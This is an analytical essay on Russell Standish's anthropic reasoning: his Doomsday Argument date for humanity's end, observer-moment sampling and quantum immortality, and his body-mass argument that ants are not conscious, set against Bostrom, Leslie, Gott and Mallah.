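# Russell Standish on the anthropic principle, observer selection and the Doomsday Argument

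## How soon the Doomsday Argument puts the end of humanity

The Doomsday Argument uses roughly how many humans were born before you to infer how many will be born after you. The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of it around 1980 but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print, in 1989, and has been its most prolific defender. In *Theory of Nothing* (2006), Russell Standish, an Australian mathematician and physicist, goes further than Leslie by calculating the expected number of years until humanity ends, which is little more than a century for someone living in 2000.

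### Leslie's version

Carter and Leslie treat your birth rank, your position in the list of all humans in order of birth, as the number on a ball drawn from an urn. There are two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw number 7 from the left-hand urn. If you initially thought each urn was equally likely to be the small one, you should now be 99.999% sure that it is the left one, because a 7 is a hundred thousand times more likely to come from the small urn than from the large one.

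The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through the human case in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Your birth rank is about 60 billion. Pretend that only two totals are possible, 200 billion humans or 200 trillion, and that the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and the rest leaves you 95% confident of the larger one. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, here all humans. So your rank had a chance of one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second, and Bayes' theorem gives

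P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.05 ÷ 200 billion) / (0.05 ÷ 200 billion + 0.95 ÷ 200 trillion) ≈ 98%.

In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) argues that your rank is evidence about the total even though every rank is improbable, because only the ratio between its chances under the two totals matters. You might have found yourself ranked above 200 billion, which would have ruled out the smaller total, so a rank below that must count somewhat in favour of the smaller total.

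A harder worry is that nothing in real life corresponds to drawing the ball. You have never known all about nuclear weapons without knowing anything about when you live, so it is unclear what fixes the probabilities you "would have had" before learning your rank. Bostrom answered this in his 1996 paper by imagining an amnesiac in an isolation chamber, but by 2002 he was less sure. In the chapter, he looks for a hypothetical situation that would force a sceptic to accept the required probabilities and does not find one, so the gap remains for anyone whose intuitions do not already favour the argument.

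Leslie's case rests on the simpler idea that you should not believe your position is highly exceptional when you could just as easily believe it is ordinary. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, imagines 100,000 technological civilisations of about the same size. One of them must be the earliest, but if everybody in all of them believed theirs was the earliest, only about one person in 100,000 would be right. Roughly one in ten of all humans born so far is alive now, so if humanity ends soon, we lived at a fairly normal time. If humanity fills the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million will have lived when we did.

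Leslie's own numbers are much milder than the textbook ones. Leslie first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40%. That multiplies the odds by about 13, whereas the two-hypothesis calculation multiplies them by 1,000. The restraint probably comes partly from Leslie's view, in *Risking human extinction* (1999), that the argument is weakened because the world is probably indeterministic. This might matter because the balls in the urn are all there before you draw, whereas if the future is really open, nothing yet settles how many humans there will be, and you are hardly a draw from a finished list. Bostrom rejects the point in a footnote without giving a reason. One possible reason is that an early rank is just as improbable given a huge total whether or not that total is already fixed. But this assumes that drawing from a list is the right picture,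 which Leslie doubts.

### Gott's version

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently developed a simpler argument, which he published in 1993. If there is nothing special about when you observe something, the fraction of its life already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 95% probability that fraction is between 2.5% and 97.5%, so its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By his argument, it had a 95% chance of lasting between another ten weeks and another 312 years, and it fell twenty years later.

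The estimate for humanity depends on whether you count years or births. If our species is 200,000 years old, Gott's range for its remaining time runs from about 5,100 to 7.8 million years. Births are the better measure because most people so far have lived late in human history, and 60 billion past births give between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future ones. Without the lower limit, there is a 95% probability that at least a twentieth of all humans who will ever live have already been born. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Our Infinite Predecessors* (2022) converts that into a maximum of about 8,000 more years at the current 140 million births a year.

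Bostrom thinks Gott's form is wrong because it ignores anything else you know. Someone who has a truck full of explosives parked near Stonehenge should not use Stonehenge's age to estimate how much longer it will last. The same goes for humanity, because we know a fair amount about the dangers it faces. Leslie's form takes that knowledge into account through the prior probabilities of 5% and 95%. The objection matters for Standish because he follows Gott.

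### Standish's date

What Standish adds is population growth. Let C be the number of births so far, b the number of births a year now, and r the rate at which births are growing. If a fraction x of all births is already past, then C(1 − x)/x births are still to come. Births growing at rate r add up to (b/r)(e^(rt) − 1) over the next t years. Set the two equal, write α for rC/b, and the time left is

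t = (1/r) ln(1 + α(1 − x)/x).

Nobody knows x, so, like Gott, Standish treats it as uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging t over all values of x gives

expected time left = α ln α / (r(α − 1)).

For the year 2000, Standish uses r = 0.0139 and α = 3.02, which gives just under 119 years. Setting x = ½ gives the median, which is almost exactly 100 years.

An α of 3.02 at that growth rate means that all past births equal only 217 years of births at the pace of the year 2000. At 140 million births a year, that is about 30 billion people, half the number Leslie and Bostrom use. Using 60 billion instead moves the expected end from 119 years away to 154.

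Carter's first estimate put the end even sooner. Carter (2022), in *Doomsday Revisited*, recalls assuming that the population had always grown exponentially at a fixed rate, which implied that past lives were only about as numerous as present ones and that humanity would end within a few generations. Under that assumption, α in Standish's formula equals 1 and the expected time is 1/r, or 72 years at the growth rate of 2000. Carter dropped the assumption after seeing United Nations figures, which showed that each doubling of the population had taken less time than the last. That history implies about ten times as many past lives as present ones, and Carter now expects something like 100 billion more lives.

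PBS Space Time's *The Doomsday Argument* also puts the number of people who have ever lived at around 100 billion. With that figure, 140 million births a year and population growth of 0.84%, α is 6 and the expected time left is 256 years. With 117 billion past births and 132 million births a year, the expected time left is 276 years. So the forecast end has moved further away since 2000. The table shows how much of this change comes from growth alone, holding past births at 100 billion and annual births at 140 million.

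| Growth in births per year | Expected years left | Median | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39% | 184 | 172 | 377 |
| 0.84% | 256 | 232 | 565 |
| 0.1% | 841 | 539 | 2,679 |
| 0.01% | 2,030 | 690 | 8,574 |
| 0 | infinite | 714 | 13,571 |

As growth falls to zero, the expected time left goes to infinity, although the median stays finite at C/b, about seven centuries. With constant births, the time left is proportional to (1 − x)/x, and the small chance that x is very close to 0 makes the average infinite. With growth, the average is finite because a growing population reaches even an enormous number of births fairly quickly.

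Standish says that slowing growth would postpone doom, and this caveat matters more than it may seem. Growth of 0.84% kept up for 256 years would leave about 70 billion people alive at the end, and hardly anyone expects that. The formula also uses growth in births, and population growth is a poor substitute at present because the population is still rising while the number of births a year has stopped rising. By that measure, the bottom row of the table applies to us, and the mean is useless. If the argument works at all, birth rank can limit the number of people still to come, but the century in Standish's forecast comes from demography.

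In Standish's formula, fast growth brings the end nearer because the remaining births are used up sooner. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that past growth is also evidence about how many births remain, and that it favours futures with many more people. He grants that we know this growth must stop and that it is hard to say how all the evidence adds up. Assuming that x is uniformly distributed ignores all this evidence, which is the same objection Bostrom makes to Gott.

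Standish concedes that the formula would have failed in the past. An ancient Greek who used it would have forecast an end that did not come. Bostrom (2002) answers the same objection, with a Cro-Magnon as the example, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*. Some people have to be early, and they will be misled, but if everybody guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a date from it. The Greek would have done better than the Cro-Magnon. On Carter's figures, each doubling of the population took about ten billion births, and there have been about six doublings since classical times, so the Greek had perhaps 40 billion predecessors. A forecast that the total would stay below twenty times that number still holds today.

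### The ways out on Standish's list

Standish lists several ways the argument could fail. The first is that there are infinitely many observers. If infinitely many humans will live, each is infinitely early and a uniform random draw from them is impossible. Bostrom agrees that it is then unclear what the argument amounts to, and Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, suggests that it may break down for an infinite sequence of experiences. But this objection only helps someone who already has reason to expect an infinite human future. An infinite universe full of other species is not enough, since each of those species could still be short-lived.

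Extraterrestrials weaken the Doomsday Argument more, provided we know enough about them. Bostrom supposes there are a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion, with ours somewhere among them. The prior probability that ours is small is still 5%. A random observer is a thousand times more likely to belong to any given large civilisation than to any given small one, so learning that you are human, before you consider your birth rank, cuts the 5% to about 0.005%. Then you learn that you are among the first 200 billion of your species. This is certain in a small civilisation and has a one-in-a-thousand chance in a large one, so the probability returns to exactly 5%. The Doomsday Argument has only undone the earlier step. But we have no idea what proportion of alien civilisations die young. Bostrom says that without this knowledge, your early rank is evidence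 that short-lived species are more common than we thought, and therefore that ours is more likely to be one of them.

Survival in a multiverse can be tested in the same way. If every possible human future happens in some branch of reality, humanity certainly survives somewhere, but that is little consolation if such branches are rare. (Quantum immortality is the separate idea that a single person would always find themselves in a surviving branch.) If physics fixed the share of branches that lead to a long future, the branches would have the same role in the argument as Bostrom's civilisations. The right estimate of humanity's chance of a long future would then be that share, with no doomsday correction. But again, nobody knows the share.

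If our descendants change so much that they fall outside our reference class, the argument predicts only that the change will come before vastly more humans have lived. Scientific American raises the question of whether turning into cyborgs would count as doom. Leslie says you may count three-armed or godlike descendants as human or leave them out, depending on whose future you are asking about. Bostrom shows that this allows too much freedom. Suppose you are sure that humans and people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will die out together. Running the argument with each group as the reference class gives two different probabilities for the same event, and no adjustment of the prior will make both of them right. You can therefore interpret doom as a change into posthumans only if you have an independent reason for excluding posthumans from the reference class.

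Standish also discusses machines replacing humans. If the machines are not conscious, they are not observers, and the replacement would be as complete a doom as extinction by an asteroid. Leslie feared this in 1996. He wrote that some artificial intelligence researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced all of us, though it was far from clear that computers would ever be conscious. If the machines are conscious and belong in our reference class, the argument applies to them too and makes it less likely that there will be very many of them. Only conscious machines outside the class would be exempt from the argument.

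Standish's other, neater suggestion is that minds might merge into a few superintelligences. These would add almost nothing to the number of births, so they could last for ages without making our place in the birth order unusual. Bostrom similarly notes that a much smaller population would reconcile the argument with very long survival, and Carter thinks that only a gradual decline in numbers can avert a sudden catastrophe. However, Standish's suggestion works only if we should count minds. If we should count moments of experience instead, a superintelligence that thinks for a million years would have a great many of them, and we would again be unusually early.

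### Whether existing is itself evidence

The most popular reply leaves the reference class alone and adds a premise. The self-indication assumption (SIA) has you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. A total of n people then gets an extra weight of n, and since your chance of any particular rank is 1/n, the two cancel:

P(n | rank) / P(m | rank) = [P(n) × n × 1/n] / [P(m) × m × 1/m] = P(n) / P(m).

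You end up back at 5%. Ken Olum defends this reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. The arithmetic is the same as for the alien civilisations, with possible people in place of actual aliens.

Bostrom's 1996 paper contains a good case for it. Three tall buildings each have 100 people asleep, one to a floor, and a fourth has three people, one on each of its lowest three floors. A die picks one building, and everyone in it wakes. If you wake, you should be 99% sure that you are in a full building, since 300 of the 303 sleepers are. If you then learn that you are on the second floor, your confidence should drop to 75%, the chance that the die picked a full building. A doomsayer who started from 75% would drop to 8% on learning the floor, and would lose money betting at those odds. Leslie's answer, as Bostrom reports it, is that the sleepers have no counterpart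 in the Doomsday Argument, because people who were never created are not unconscious people who might be woken, and you could not have found yourself to be one of them.

By 2002 Bostrom had rejected the self-indication assumption (SIA), mainly because when you do not know your birth rank, nothing cancels the extra weight it gives to theories with more observers. In his example, physicists in 2100 have two theories left, equally well supported. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos and the other a trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them not to bother with the deciding experiment, because the second theory is already a trillion times likelier. Under SIA, this "presumptuous philosopher" is right. SIA also makes you certain that the universe is infinite if you gave that any chance beforehand, and Bostrom thinks that no one can settle such a question by reasoning alone.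 The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, likewise finds several of the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive.

Defenders of SIA reply that the alternatives are worse. Matthew Adelstein argues that they all lead to the Doomsday Argument and to even stranger conclusions. *The Noonday Argument* (2021), which rejects the doomsday reasoning on other grounds, makes a related point that the doomsayer is also a presumptuous philosopher, extremely certain about distant times without having observed them. It is hard to say whether inferring the size of the cosmos from one's own existence is more presumptuous than inferring the fate of the species from a count of births. Bostrom avoids the choice by allowing a narrower reference class.

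SIA may not defeat the Doomsday Argument. The extra observers it favours could live anywhere in the universe, so SIA need not give us a reason to expect more of them here. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, builds a version of the argument on that basis and finds that, with or without SIA, the risk of global catastrophe is about 0.2% a year over the coming century, or roughly 18% in total. Leslie's conclusion has become more modest. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) holds that how to apply this kind of reasoning is controversial, but that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy cannot be high.

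## Whether we are sampled as whole lives or as single moments

The doomsday calculations count each person once, however long they live. Bostrom and Standish both think this is too simple and that we should reason about observer moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience. Bostrom uses them to avoid the Doomsday Argument's conclusion, whereas Standish keeps the argument and also uses them to conclude that none of us will ever experience our own death.

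### Bostrom's changing reference class

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom turns to observer moments because sampling whole lives gives absurd results in some simple cases. Suppose Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of people will descend from them. Adam decides that they will have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If Adam is a random draw from all humans, he would be very unlikely to be one of the first two if billions followed. So he should be almost certain that a wounded deer will come, even though he has no ordinary evidence of one.

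Under the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), you reason as if your present moment, rather than your whole life, were a random draw from its reference class. This alone doesn't help Adam, because his moments are as unusually early as he is. SSSA helps because moments at which you know different things can have different reference classes. While he waits for the deer, Adam can leave out the moments of people who know that they live thousands of years later.

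Bostrom's clearest example is a machine that tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads, it also creates a second man, with a white beard, in another room. You wake up in the dark in one of these rooms and think tails has a probability of ½. Then the light comes on and you see that your beard is black. If you are a random draw from all the men created, this was certain on tails and had a chance of ½ on heads, so the probability of tails rises to ⅔. This is a miniature Doomsday Argument, in which learning that you are the first man makes a small population more likely. But if your reference class now contains only moments of seeing a black beard, you were bound to see one however the coin landed, and the probability of tails stays at ½.

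Bostrom's general rule is the Observation Equation. Every moment that fits your evidence gets the weight

P(the world it is in) / (number of moments in that world that belong to its reference class).

The probability of a hypothesis is the share of this weight in worlds where the hypothesis is true. In the earlier example, the total number of humans is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If the class includes every human moment and lives are equally long, the denominator is a thousand times larger for 200 trillion, and the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%. If the class includes only moments of people who know they live in the early 21st century, the denominator is the same for both totals and the probability stays at 5%.

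However, Bostrom can't make the reference class as narrow as he likes. If it contained only moments exactly like yours, any theory on which somebody somewhere has your experience would predict that experience perfectly. In a large enough universe, random matter will occasionally form a deluded physicist who seems to measure any value you choose, so no measurement could count against any theory. The class has to be wide enough to rule this out and narrow enough that Adam has no reason to be confident a deer will appear. Bostrom thinks the choice within those limits may be partly subjective, which gives him some of the freedom he objected to in Leslie's choice of reference classes. He has shown that you can reasonably decline to accept the doomsday conclusion, but not that it is false.

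### Standish's ordered moments

Standish treats an observer moment as one discrete state of an observer's knowledge. Under his TIME postulate, observers must experience these states in order. You could only have reached your present moment from the one before, so it is not a random draw from all moments. Only your birth moment is a random draw, since nothing came before it. After that, quantum mechanics gives the probability of each next moment.

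This is relative self-sampling. The alternative, absolute self-sampling, draws your present moment from all moments at once. If m is the measure of a moment, meaning the weight it has in the draw, the two rules are

absolute: P(now a) = m(a) / (total m of all moments)

relative: P(next b, given now a) = m(b) / (total m of all moments that can follow a).

Stathis Papaioannou made a good case for the relative rule in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah* (2009), a thread that Standish started on the Everything List, an email forum. Suppose you did something extremely dangerous as a child and survived. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch, so you died in most branches and have far more childhood moments than adult ones. But you don't expect to jump back into childhood, because you can only go on to moments that follow from this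 one.

The relative rule leads to quantum immortality. Suppose a quantum event has a 50% chance of killing you instantly. Only the branch where you live contains a next moment, so that branch gets all the probability. The same happens with every later danger, provided you survive in some branch. The logician Bruno Marchal remarked on the same forum in 2007 that relative sampling formally implies immortality and absolute sampling does not.

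Standish must also assume that no conscious state makes death certain, which nobody has proved. Quantum mechanics leaves a tiny chance of surviving almost anything, but the argument requires every conscious state to have a conscious successor, even the last moment of awareness in a failing brain. The physicist Max Tegmark, who made the thought experiment famous, doubts that ordinary deaths work this way. He expects his brain cells to give out gradually until the final death is an anticlimax. Standish says this only describes what immortality might be like. On his view, quantum immortality means you get a "good innings", and after that you might become senile, be uploaded to a computer or be reborn as a different consciousness. This makes the theory easier to believe, but it removes most of what people want from immortality.

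### Why we are not extremely old

The physicist Jacques Mallah objects that if we never experience death, most of our moments lie at great ages, so we should expect to be very old. If people lived 80 normal years and then a million more, only 0.008% of their moments would fall within a normal lifespan. If you initially thought such an afterlife was as likely as none, discovering that you are 40 should reduce its probability to about 0.008%. With an infinite afterlife, the probability falls to zero.

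This is the Doomsday Argument applied to a single life, and it is hard to accept alongside quantum immortality. Jesse Mazer, another member of the forum, found both plausible. He could see how to reconcile them only if immortal minds keep having experiences in which they believe they have lived for only a few decades. He suggested that future minds might have to replay each other's whole lives to merge.

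Standish has a much simpler answer. If your birth moment is the only thing drawn at random, your age is not random, and every immortal has to be 40 before reaching a million. Mallah admits that young immortals who used his argument would be wrong, but says that their moments make up a zero share of all moments. This resembles Bostrom's answer about the Cro-Magnon, except that there some people are right and others are wrong, while every immortal is wrong when young and right later. It isn't obvious why immortals should be surprised to be young.

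If the relative rule is coherent, Mallah's objection does not apply to it. But under that rule, no ordinary age can ever count as evidence against immortality.

### Whether absolute sampling makes us infants

Standish also argues that absolute sampling refutes itself. Mallah (2009) restated the objection from old age in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, and Standish replied that by this reasoning "we should be neonatal infants".

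If everyone lives for 80 years, though, a random moment falls in the first year of life with probability 1/80 and after the age of 18 with probability 62/80, or about 78%, so it is no surprise to find oneself an adult. Even if half of all children died at five and the rest lived to 60, about 65% of moments would be adult ones and 3% would fall in the first year.

The reply looks better if you compare single states. Suppose your life splits into two equally likely versions every year. By age 30 there are about a billion versions of you, each with about a billionth of the measure you had at birth. Your newborn state is about a billion times more probable than any one of your states at 30. Mallah guessed that Standish had this in mind, and answered that the billion small measures add up to the original one. The total falls only as people die. If 10% of people die between the ages of four and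 30, being 30 is only slightly less likely than being four.

The reply depends on picking the most probable state, even though sampling would give you a typical one. Standish makes the same mistake in an appendix to *Theory of Nothing*. It is like expecting to roll a 1 on an eighty-sided die because the die is slightly loaded towards 1.

The computer engineer Wei Dai makes a better objection to absolute sampling in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007). He imagines that you are a simulated prisoner whose captor rolls a ten-sided die and makes 90 extra copies of you if it lands on 0. You must then guess whether it was a 0, and the captor will support your family if you are right. Across the ten equally likely outcomes there are 100 copies of you, and 91 of them are in the world with the 0, so absolute sampling gives a 91% probability that it was a 0. But Dai would guess that it wasn't, because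 that helps the family in nine worlds out of ten. He concludes that we should ignore these probabilities and think directly about the outcomes we care about. His example shows that absolute sampling can be a poor guide to action, but it doesn't show that the 91% is wrong. If the prize were a private pleasure for each copy that guessed correctly, the 91% would be the right probability to use.

### Counting branches

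Leslie saw that many worlds could also lead to the opposite problem. If every moment in every branch has equal weight, your moments multiply as the branches do, and nearly all of them come at the end of your life. With one split a year for 80 years, half of your moments would fall in the last year and only about one in a quadrillion before the age of 30. Real branching is much faster, so on this weighting you should expect to be about to die.

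*The Quantum Doomsday Argument* discusses the closely related puzzle of why it seems reasonable to be indifferent between places you might be in an ordinary universe, but not between branches. Its answer is to treat the branches as alternative possibilities, and we don't normally assume that two possibilities are equally likely just because there are two of them. In quantum mechanics, the Born rule already supplies unequal weights by making the probability of an outcome proportional to its squared amplitude.

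Under the Born rule, each split divides the existing measure among the branches without adding any. The infant argument is mistaken because it considers only how little measure each later state has, and the deathbed argument because it considers only how many of those states there are. Multiplying the number of states by the measure of each gives ordinary ages again. Leslie's point is a good reason not to count branches equally, but it does not refute Mallah's version of absolute sampling.

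### Why Standish can keep the Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument requires only that your birth moment be drawn at random, because your birth rank never changes afterwards. Relative sampling keeps that random draw. Mallah's objection also requires that your age be drawn at random, which Standish rejects, so he can consistently accept the Doomsday Argument while rejecting Mallah's objection. He was still using birth ranks in 2007, in a reply in the thread Dai had started.

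In that reply, Standish says that doom need only mean a decline in population, perhaps to a billion over the next couple of centuries. He counts the ancient Greek's forecast as correct because the population fell significantly around 200 BCE. But if a temporary fall counts as doom, we can't learn much from the argument about how many people are still to come.

Relative sampling does strengthen Standish's suggestion that minds might merge into a few superintelligences, because each of them would count only once.

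But treating births as random draws is in tension with quantum immortality. If people can be reborn as a different consciousness after they die, as Standish allows, some births continue earlier lives. Those births are not first moments, so Standish has no reason to sample them at random. He also still needs an absolute measure over birth moments. Quentin Anciaux, who defended relative sampling in the 2009 thread, called absolute measure nonsense, but Standish can't reject it entirely without also giving up the Doomsday Argument.

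### What survivors should conclude

Mallah's own case against quantum immortality doesn't depend on how old we are. He imagines a quantum event that leaves you with a few minutes to live in half of the branches. During those minutes, both dying and unharmed versions of you exist, and taking the risk was clearly unwise. The unharmed versions gain nothing when the others die. Mallah argues that a quicker death would leave them in the same position, so losing half your measure is in practice a 50% chance of death. He wrote the paper partly because people had considered acting on the opposite belief.

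He had made the same argument in 1998, comparing the loss to killing 50 of 100 copies of you. Finney (1998), in *Re: Quantum Theory of Immortality*, replied that if the copies are identical, you are still alive. Turchin, in *Forever and Again*, argues that merging timelines could make up for the lost measure, but this only works if you count everyone who ends up in the same state as you as having been you all along.

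Everett reportedly believed his many-worlds theory guaranteed him immortality. Most modern discussions reject the idea, even those by believers in many worlds, according to *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023). But *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that rejecting it is harder than it looks for those who want to add as little as possible to the physics, such as the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace.

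*Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) examines Tegmark's claim that survival is evidence for many worlds, at least for the survivor. Papineau disagrees, arguing that you learn that you are the survivor, which is no more likely with many worlds than with one. The philosopher Roger White uses the same reasoning to argue that a multiverse doesn't explain why our universe is suitable for life, since other universes do nothing to make this one suitable. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* concludes that Papineau's and White's arguments succeed or fail together, although Papineau, Carroll and Wallace are all open to the multiverse explanation. Papineau's argument also seems to need some fact beyond physics and psychology about which survivor is really you.

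Mallah offers a way to avoid these problems. If 200 out of 10 billion people take a 50% risk, about 100 survive whether there are many worlds or one. A random person is equally likely to be a survivor in both cases, so survival is not evidence for either. A single universe whose physical constants were set at random, by contrast, would probably contain no observers. Standish can't use this reasoning because it counts all observers together. On the relative rule, your survival was certain if there are many worlds and had a probability of ½ if there is one, so he has to agree with Tegmark that it is evidence for many worlds.

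On the other issue, what to expect beforehand, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separates the question of what will happen from the question of where you will find yourself. The second question is what your successor will experience, assuming you have one. Relative sampling answers it without conflicting with the Born rule. But given that you will experience something, you will be alive to experience it even if there is only one world. Many worlds only add the guarantee that some successor exists.

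Papineau thinks you should care about every branch, including those without you, and Carroll says that the survival of one version doesn't compensate the others. The paper finds no objective way to settle this. Mallah and Standish could agree that, after ten 50% risks of death, 1/1,024 of your original measure is left and every survivor remembers surviving ten times, but they would still disagree about whether you had lost anything.

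## Which beings count as observers, and why Standish excludes ants

In *Ants are not Conscious*, Standish (2008) takes the reference class to be all conscious beings and uses the fact that he is human to work out which animals belong to it. He concludes that the great majority of animals, including ants, are probably not conscious. Most people who make arguments of this kind instead start by deciding who is in the reference class, then ask how unusual they are within it.

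### Working backwards to the reference class

A case adapted from the online notes *anthropic reasoning intro notes on bostrom* shows how this works. A man is in one room and a chimpanzee in another, and you think there is a 50% chance that chimpanzees are conscious. You then find that you are the man. If the chimpanzee is conscious, you had a ½ chance of being the man, and if it isn't, you were certain to be the man. So the probability that it isn't conscious rises to ⅔. With 99 chimpanzees, the probability that they aren't conscious rises to 99%.

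Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* quotes a similar argument from Leslie. A plan calls for rearing three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. If you learn that you are one of these people and are female, you should be almost certain that the large group was female. Leslie defends this by pointing out that if everybody bets this way, 5,000 people win and three lose. Standish can't use that defence because ants don't bet, so if they are conscious, every creature that uses his argument is wrong.

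As with posthumans, Leslie would let you choose the class to suit your question. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom explains this by imagining that the balls in the urn have different colours and you want to know how many are red. You can count dark pink as red or not, as long as you stick to your choice. If you are asking only about humans, you can leave ants out, and then you can't infer anything about them from being human.

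In 1996, Bostrom argued that the reference class can't include oak trees, because you could never have turned out to be an oak, but he did not settle which thinking beings belong in it. His later chapter *Observation Selection Theory Applied* proposes that an argument about observers is scientifically solid if it gives the same result for any reasonable choice of reference class.

Standish's argument does badly by that standard. If you limit the reference class to beings that can reflect on their own existence, you would expect to be human even if every ant were conscious. Standish anticipates this objection and says his paper can also be read as an argument about which beings belong in that class, rather than about consciousness itself, which would leave open whether ants are conscious.

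### Why being Australian is no surprise

The simplest argument that ants are not conscious is that there are so many of them that, if they were, we should expect to be ants. They make up 15–20% of the mass of all land animals, and a suburban garden can hold as many ants as a city has people. But Standish notes that the same reasoning seems to show that Chinese people are not conscious, because China has about 50 times as many people as Australia, where he was born. He calls this the Chinese paradox.

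His first answer is that about 80% of people are not Chinese, so not being Chinese is hardly surprising. He then asks how large a country you should expect to be born in. The number of countries with population x is roughly proportional to 1/x. Since each has x people, the total number of people living in countries of a given size is about the same for every size, and a random person is about equally likely to come from a country of any size.

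However, "equally likely" here means that equal ranges of population get equal chances. A person is as likely to live in a country of 10 to 20 million people as in one of 1,010 to 1,020 million. If the rule held up to China's population, only about 2% of people would live in countries no more populous than Australia, which would make being Australian a little surprising.

Standish finds that a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of a country's population follows a bell curve, explains the data about 100 billion times better than the 1/x rule. He infers that you are more likely to come from a middle-ranked country like Kuwait or Estonia than from India or China, although he says the effect is small. This can't be right as a count of people, because India and China had 2.4 billion between them. His population figures give a better answer to the paradox. About 2.1 billion people, nearly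 a third of humanity, lived in countries of 10 to 100 million, including Australia.

This answer doesn't apply to ants. Most people are not Chinese, but if ants were conscious, they would far outnumber conscious people. We also have excellent independent reasons to think that Chinese people are conscious.

### The body-mass calculation

Ants are a whole family of species, and it seems unfair to compare them with a single species like ours. Standish therefore asks about body mass, which doesn't depend on how biologists classify animals. Let P(m) be the share of animals with mass m, and S(m) the share of species. Damuth's law states that the population density of a species is proportional to m^(−3/4), so

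P(m) ∝ S(m) × m^(−3/4).

A study of grassland insects found that S(m) is proportional to the square root of P(m). Putting that in gives

P(m) ∝ P(m)^(1/2) × m^(−3/4), and therefore P(m) ∝ m^(−3/2).

If m₀ is the mass of the lightest conscious animal, the share of conscious animals that weigh more than 10 kg is √(m₀ / 10 kg). If m₀ is one microgram, about the mass of a small nematode worm, the share is one in 100,000.

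A low chance of the evidence is not the same as a low chance of the hypothesis, so Standish turns to Bayes' theorem. Let A be the hypothesis that all animals down to a certain size are conscious, and B the observation that you weigh more than 10 kg. Then

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

He sets P(A) to 1, on the grounds that any lower value would only count further against A. For P(B), he adapts Gott's rule. If you are a random conscious being, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the heaviest 5%. So you can be 95% confident that P(B) is above 5%, and in general you can have confidence c that it is above 1 − c. That makes P(A | B) less than P(B | A)/(1 − c). Setting this limit equal to 1 − c gives

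confidence that A is wrong = 1 − √P(B | A).

| Animals assumed to be conscious | Lightest animal | Chance of weighing over 10 kg | Confidence that this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All down to nematodes | 1 µg | 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% |
| All down to ants | 60 µg to 2 mg | about 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| All mammals | 2 g (pygmy shrew) | about 1 in 70 | about 90% |

Standish says that 90% is not statistically significant, so he doesn't rule out that all mammals are conscious.

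### Problems with the calculation

The values for P(A) and P(B) contradict each other. If A is certain, P(B) must equal P(B | A), and A remains certain whatever you weigh. The formula also uses the same evidence twice, because Gott's rule already assumes that your weight is fairly typical of conscious beings.

A proper calculation needs a prior below 1 and a rival hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis that all animals down to nematodes are conscious has a prior of 50%, and that on the rival hypothesis 5% of conscious beings weigh over 10 kg. The probability that all these animals are conscious then falls to 0.02%, which strengthens Standish's conclusion about nematodes. But the calculation also strengthens the case against all mammals being conscious. If the rival hypothesis is that only humans are conscious, nearly all observers weigh over 10 kg, and the probability that all mammals are conscious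 falls from 50% to about 1.4%. Many people would see that as a reason to doubt the method.

Standish chose the 10 kg line for the sake of argument, knowing he was above it. The exact line doesn't matter much. For nematodes, a line at 1 kg gives a chance of one in 32,000, and a line at 70 kg gives one in 260,000. The choice of mass as the feature to compare matters more, because every creature is unusual in some way, and you can make almost any hypothesis look bad by picking the right feature afterwards. Mass is at least more relevant than nationality, because heavier animals tend to have larger brains.

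The power law is doubtful. It implies that the number of species keeps rising as animals get smaller, but the grassland study found the most species at intermediate sizes. It also applies a pattern found in insects to everything from the smallest worms to animals ten billion times heavier. Still, small animals vastly outnumber large ones on any estimate, so a better law would change the figures more than the conclusion.

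A requires every animal of ant size or larger to be conscious, so a single unconscious species of beetle would make it false even if ants were conscious. Standish would do better to count ants directly. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. If only ants and humans were conscious, your chance of being human would be one in 2.5 million. The chance would be even lower on Standish's view that only births are random draws, because most ants have much shorter lives than people.

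Standish thinks the same reasoning predicts that we belong to a rare species. Among animals of similar size, the number of individuals in the rth most common species is proportional to r^(−1.9), so most species are rare. But there were about six billion humans when he was writing, and a species can survive with about a thousand members. He answers that humans were scarce for most of our history, so our total over time may be similar to that of other species our size. He adds that anyone born human is likely to be born when there are many humans.

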